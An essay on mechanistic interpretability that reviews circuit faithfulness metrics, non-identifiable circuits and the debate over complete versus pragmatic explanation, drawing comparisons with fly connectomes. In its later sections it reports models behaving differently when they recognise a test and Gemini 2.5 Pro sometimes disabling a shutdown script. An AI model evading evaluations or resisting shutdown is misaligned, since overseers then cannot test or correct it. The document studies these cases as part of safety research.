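*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to say when a circuit in a language model is good enough. It examines how the smallest GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the model from attending to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

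They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Call this lead $F(M)$ for the whole model and $F(C)$ for the circuit, with everything else frozen at its average activation. They then set three tests:

- The circuit is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- It is complete if $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's parts, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher has removed those parts.
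- It is minimal if, for every part, there is some set of other parts whose removal makes that part important.

Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a lead of 4. A circuit with only one route also has a lead of 4, so it looks perfectly faithful. If researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while the model's stays at 4, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

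GPT-2 also has backup components. When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in their circuit. In the simulated fly, other inhibitory neurons similarly took over from I1.

The final circuit had a lead of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model, so it was 87% faithful. Every part passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1%. The circuit did well on the completeness test when the team removed random parts or whole groups, but when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole lead. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, so the team could not have told from faithfulness alone that anything was missing.

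The explanation did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the *other* name should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the rate at which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Repeating John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

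### How the score depends on the test

The 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. They removed connections instead of whole heads, replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or ignored which word each head was supposed to act on. Some versions gave scores above 100%, where the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, and others gave scores below zero, where the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The version that best fitted the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%.

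The score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both leads average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores on real sentences varied at least this much, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still do badly on many individual sentences.

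Changing the sentences can also change the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits on one kind of sentence, then tested them on other kinds. With 5% of GPT-2's connections, a circuit found on plain two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.41 on ones with added filler, where 1 would mean full recovery. The circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the plain ones, higher than the circuit found on the plain sentences themselves. These scores are so low that they mainly show a weakness of this method at this circuit size, and are weak evidence about whether GPT-2 really uses different circuits.

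### Networks with a known circuit

A network whose circuit is already known would be a useful test of these methods. A program called Tracr can produce one by turning a short algorithm directly into the weights of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues used two Tracr models that earlier researchers had chosen as tests. At each position in a text, one of them outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter "x".

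Even in this model, people can disagree about which connections belong in the circuit. One connection carries only the position of each character. If researchers set it to zero, the model fails, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. If they instead replace its value with the one from another text, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems unnecessary.

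The earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods that replace values, but scored them against the circuit that setting values to zero would require. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that replacing values would require, and changed two of them to test connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly in both models.

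This is encouraging because it means some disagreements between methods come from researchers asking different questions. It also limits what a planted circuit can prove, since researchers have to decide whether tracking position is part of the task before they can mark any answer as correct. Two tiny models written by hand may also be much tidier than a trained one.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

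Researchers who use the same test might still find different circuits. Méloux and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that each got every answer right without the rest of the network.

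Each circuit also had many consistent explanations, with an average of about 536 and a total of 45,543 across all the circuits. For example, suppose that a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. This result is more worrying than the number of circuits, because such interventions are usually the strongest evidence researchers have.

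As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right, and the team doubts that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

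The problem may be less severe for tasks other than XOR, though. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get just four yes-or-no answers right, and there are only 16 possible sets of answers. Many parts of a network could match XOR by chance. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model has to do far more with its units, which may rule out many alternative explanations.

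Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't test every circuit in it, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Those layers had only a handful of units and a simple yes-or-no task, so the result is weak evidence about networks with harder tasks. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation of why the parts outside a circuit don't matter. Wang and colleagues' completeness test has a similar requirement, which their own circuit failed to meet.

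## Arguments over whether complete explanation should be the goal

People who want a complete explanation of an AI model mostly want to show that it contains nothing dangerous. Explaining a hundred of its behaviours can't show that, because a harmful mechanism could lie in a part nobody examined. Other researchers think partial explanations are good enough, or doubt that complete ones exist.

### Showing that something is absent

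Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance on a sample of inputs, but a claim such as "this model will never lie" covers every input. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that researchers might one day support such a claim by finding a complete set of the model's features and examining each one, which would in some sense cover everything the model can do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and it depends on first dealing with superposition and making the methods work on large models.

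Ordinary testing can't replace a complete explanation. If testers draw a million prompts at random from those a model receives and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about three prompts in a million. If people send it a billion prompts a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

The model may also behave differently during tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the direction might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, but the DeepMind team doubts it.

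*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) applies this argument to regulation. Tests provide evidence about what a model outputs in the test environment, not what it represents internally, so they can't show that it has no hidden objectives. The paper proposes a pilot to see whether evidence from inside models can fill the gap. If that evidence isn't reproducible enough, the paper argues, regulators should ask developers to prove less instead of accepting weaker evidence for the same claims. That seems right, and on the evidence so far, regulators may well have to reduce what they ask developers to prove.

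Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), also worries that people who can't see a model's mechanisms will struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour. But he says success isn't all or nothing, and he asks for an "MRI for AI" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, rather than for proof. He bets that such a tool will exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

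Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. That would be about 3%, far below the roughly 40% of synaptic links that the best fly maps assign to neurons at both ends. The comparison is rough, because the total number of synaptic links was measured but the billion concepts are an estimate.

A simple calculation shows how much a partial list could help. Suppose that a harmful mechanism uses $k$ features, that the list contains each of them with probability $c$, and that finding any one would reveal the mechanism. The chance of missing it is

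$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-c)^k$$

If features were missing at random, researchers with 3% coverage would miss a five-feature mechanism 86% of the time and a hundred-feature mechanism only 5% of the time. With 40% coverage, they would miss the five-feature mechanism 8% of the time. Under that assumption, a partial list could catch most large mechanisms. But features probably aren't missing at random, because dictionaries tend to find common features first, and a mechanism that activates only on rare inputs would be among the last to appear. To catch a mechanism, a researcher would also have to recognise one of its features as suspicious.

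Even a complete list of features would not be enough if the features were unreliable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. In the worst layer of one set of autoencoders for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed more than half of the 20 strongest features. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of such replacements.

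Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a dictionary's output can differ from the original over a set of rewordings. Further training lowered the limit for one autoencoder by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same. The method works on one layer at a time and can't yet handle a whole model, so proving that a large model will never do something is still far off.

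### A map made before the questions

Fly biologists want a complete map for a different reason. They can use it to answer questions that nobody had when they made it. Aiming for completeness also lets them know when the work is finished. Gerald Rubin of the Janelia Research Campus, where biologists made MANC, has called the map a well-defined problem.

The first argument has held up well. According to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025), neuroscientists around the world now use FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain that hundreds of scientists completed in 2024. Sebastian Seung, one of its leaders, told The Transmitter that such maps have taken years off the search for neurons behind particular behaviours, because researchers can skip experiments that the wiring rules out. The DNb08 neurons, for example, were already in the map when a simulation gave biologists a reason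 to study them.

This argument is weaker for artificial networks. Fruit flies share most of their cell types, and the species changes little from year to year, while companies frequently replace their models. If features and circuits recur across models, work on one will help with the next. If they mostly don't, Olah writes, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The evidence on recurrence is mixed, since even two dictionaries for the same network can differ in most of their features.

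### The 2012 debate and what followed

Biologists were already arguing about this goal before they had the fly maps. Hutton's *Brain Brawl* recounts the 2012 debate between Seung and Movshon, in which Seung complained that the pressure to publish the next paper and win the next grant makes neuroscientists short-sighted. He thought tracing every connection could show how brains store memories and what goes wrong in disorders such as schizophrenia.

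Movshon thought a connectome was the wrong way to collect information about the brain, though he wasn't against collecting it. A connectome maps the connections of one individual, while he wanted to know what different brains have in common. He also doubted that researchers could work out the computation from the connections, partly because memory may depend on molecules inside cells, which a wiring map would not show. He preferred neuroscience as a "cottage industry" of many small laboratories running focused projects that test hypotheses.

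NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) says the real dispute was over grand projects and resources, since both men accepted that connectomes were feasible and useful. It also describes an awkward exchange for Seung, who blamed the limited results from the worm's connectome partly on the difficulty of recording from its neurons. The moderator, Carl Zimmer, replied that this shouldn't matter if wiring explains function.

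Seung said he would be happy to see a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime. A consortium released such a map 13 years later, in April 2025, and had also recorded the neurons' activity, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Movshon's point about individuals is also weaker for flies now, because biologists have several maps and can match most of the cells between them.

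His point about computation has held up better. At a second debate, he said that knowing the form of neural circuits is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding brain function, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016). The experiments on worms and the cell properties missing from fly simulations strongly support his claim that it is not sufficient.

The claim that a complete map is "not necessary" is harder to judge. The Transmitter describes a model of the fly's visual system that Benjamin Cowley built before the full brain map existed. His team silenced neurons in courting males, recorded how their behaviour changed, and trained a network on the results. The map later confirmed some of the model's predictions. But physiologists had looked for the walking circuit for decades without identifying it in any animal, and both groups that have proposed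 candidates for the fly's circuit used the map.

Moritz Helmstaedter, Movshon's opponent in 2016, argued that nobody yet knew how much detail an explanation needs, so it was better to measure than to assume. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Watch the Great Debate on Connectomics* (2016) summarises his position as "Measure and we'll know". This is a good argument for mapping flies but a poor one for artificial networks, because researchers already have all the measurements of those networks and still don't know which level of detail to use.

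### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, has publicly changed his mind about complete explanation. He led the work on modular addition, which is still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

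*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Sparse dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error. When researchers remove one component, others take over its function. Models designed to be readable cost too much to compete with the best ones. Other groups' results, including those on backup heads and sparse models, support all three points.

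The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task that would show progress on it, and first tries the methods that take the least effort. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal. The researchers told it that asking for the next problem would lead to it being shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that allowing shutdown came before everything else, it always complied.

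This was much quicker than tracing a circuit, and changing the prompt tested the explanation. The test doesn't show that every model resists shutdown for the same reason. The team mentions later work by another group in which some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

The team also changed its opinion of its own methods after measuring success on tasks. It had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts, without any dictionary of sparse features. The team still finds dictionaries useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

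Google DeepMind answers the question "Aren't you just giving up?" by saying that, in a strictly technical sense, it is. But it says its goal was always to make advanced AI go well, and it doesn't think that requires near-complete explanation.

### The case against settling for less

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, replied the same month in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail, and that future systems may differ a lot from current ones. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can leave a programmer with wrong assumptions that a proper debugger would quickly expose.

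Gao also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has room to measure progress by gradually moving to stricter tests. But it supports the other side at least as well, because researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer to a standard on which everything scores zero. The weaker measures do show progress. His team's sparse circuits are far smaller than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2, though he concedes that randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

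*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that success on tasks and understanding are different goals, and that pursuing success tends to displace understanding. If researchers compare every method with easier ones that ignore a model's internals, they will keep the methods that perform better, whether or not those methods explain anything. The DeepMind team partly anticipates this by including tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. But someone has to think of the goal before training it into a model, so these tasks don't help much with dangers that nobody has imagined.

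### Whether a compact explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability has much to find. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably be made far smaller.

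The results from small networks are consistent with this. The modular addition network has a short explanation, but the network is far larger than its task requires, and ARC has failed to explain a much smaller one. These results don't settle whether the processes inside a language model are simple, and some researchers start from the opposite assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

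A complete explanation can be long. People use the fly connectome by looking up the part they need, rather than remembering the whole map. An explanation of a language model could likewise be a very long document that people search.

A commenter on Gao's essay objects that being certain of the answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which requires all the detail again. For instance, the map leaves out the giant fibre's gap junctions, so someone who looked up only its synapses would wrongly conclude that it could hardly trigger a jump. The commenter used to hope that people could get much more reliable answers without reaching certainty, but became less optimistic, partly because components take over from one another.

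Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that simplifying a model loses the rare cases, which is where the risks often are. The DeepMind team similarly thinks networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules. The team is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects, which is reasonable for fixing a known fault but not enough to support a claim that a model will never do something.

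Simple circuits can sometimes predict unusual cases, such as the sparse model's mistake with long nested lists, but the circuit for sentences about Mary and John does badly on many individual sentences.

### Where to spend the effort

Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to have fewer resources. They describe the returns from more than a decade of work as roughly nonexistent, and cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, which people can find and change without tracing a circuit. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is a similar tool, so in practice the sceptics and the pragmatists often recommend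 the same thing.

"Nonexistent" is too strong. Christopher Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability has led to better image classifiers and new model designs. Most of Potts's examples made models more capable, not safer, but there is also some evidence of safety benefits. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

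Time matters as much as money. In 2025, Amodei thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, probably before his "MRI" was ready, and he asked companies and governments to support more interpretability research. The DeepMind team also takes short timelines seriously but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that most additional researchers should do work that could prove useful within a few years. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treated the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate research programmes, and listed incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems.

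Fly biologists could at least tell funders what they would deliver. Proofreading the male fly's map took about 44 person-years, and other laboratories can use the result indefinitely. Even such a case doesn't guarantee funding to map larger animals. The New York Times (2025) reported that the US government had cut support for the programme behind the planned map of a whole mouse brain by 40% in one year and another 20% in the next.

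Nobody can yet offer a similar estimate for a leading language model, because nobody can say what a complete explanation would contain. Gao suggests starting smaller, with a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Researchers would still have to agree on what counts as fully interpretable, but they could test their explanation on a model that isn't about to change.
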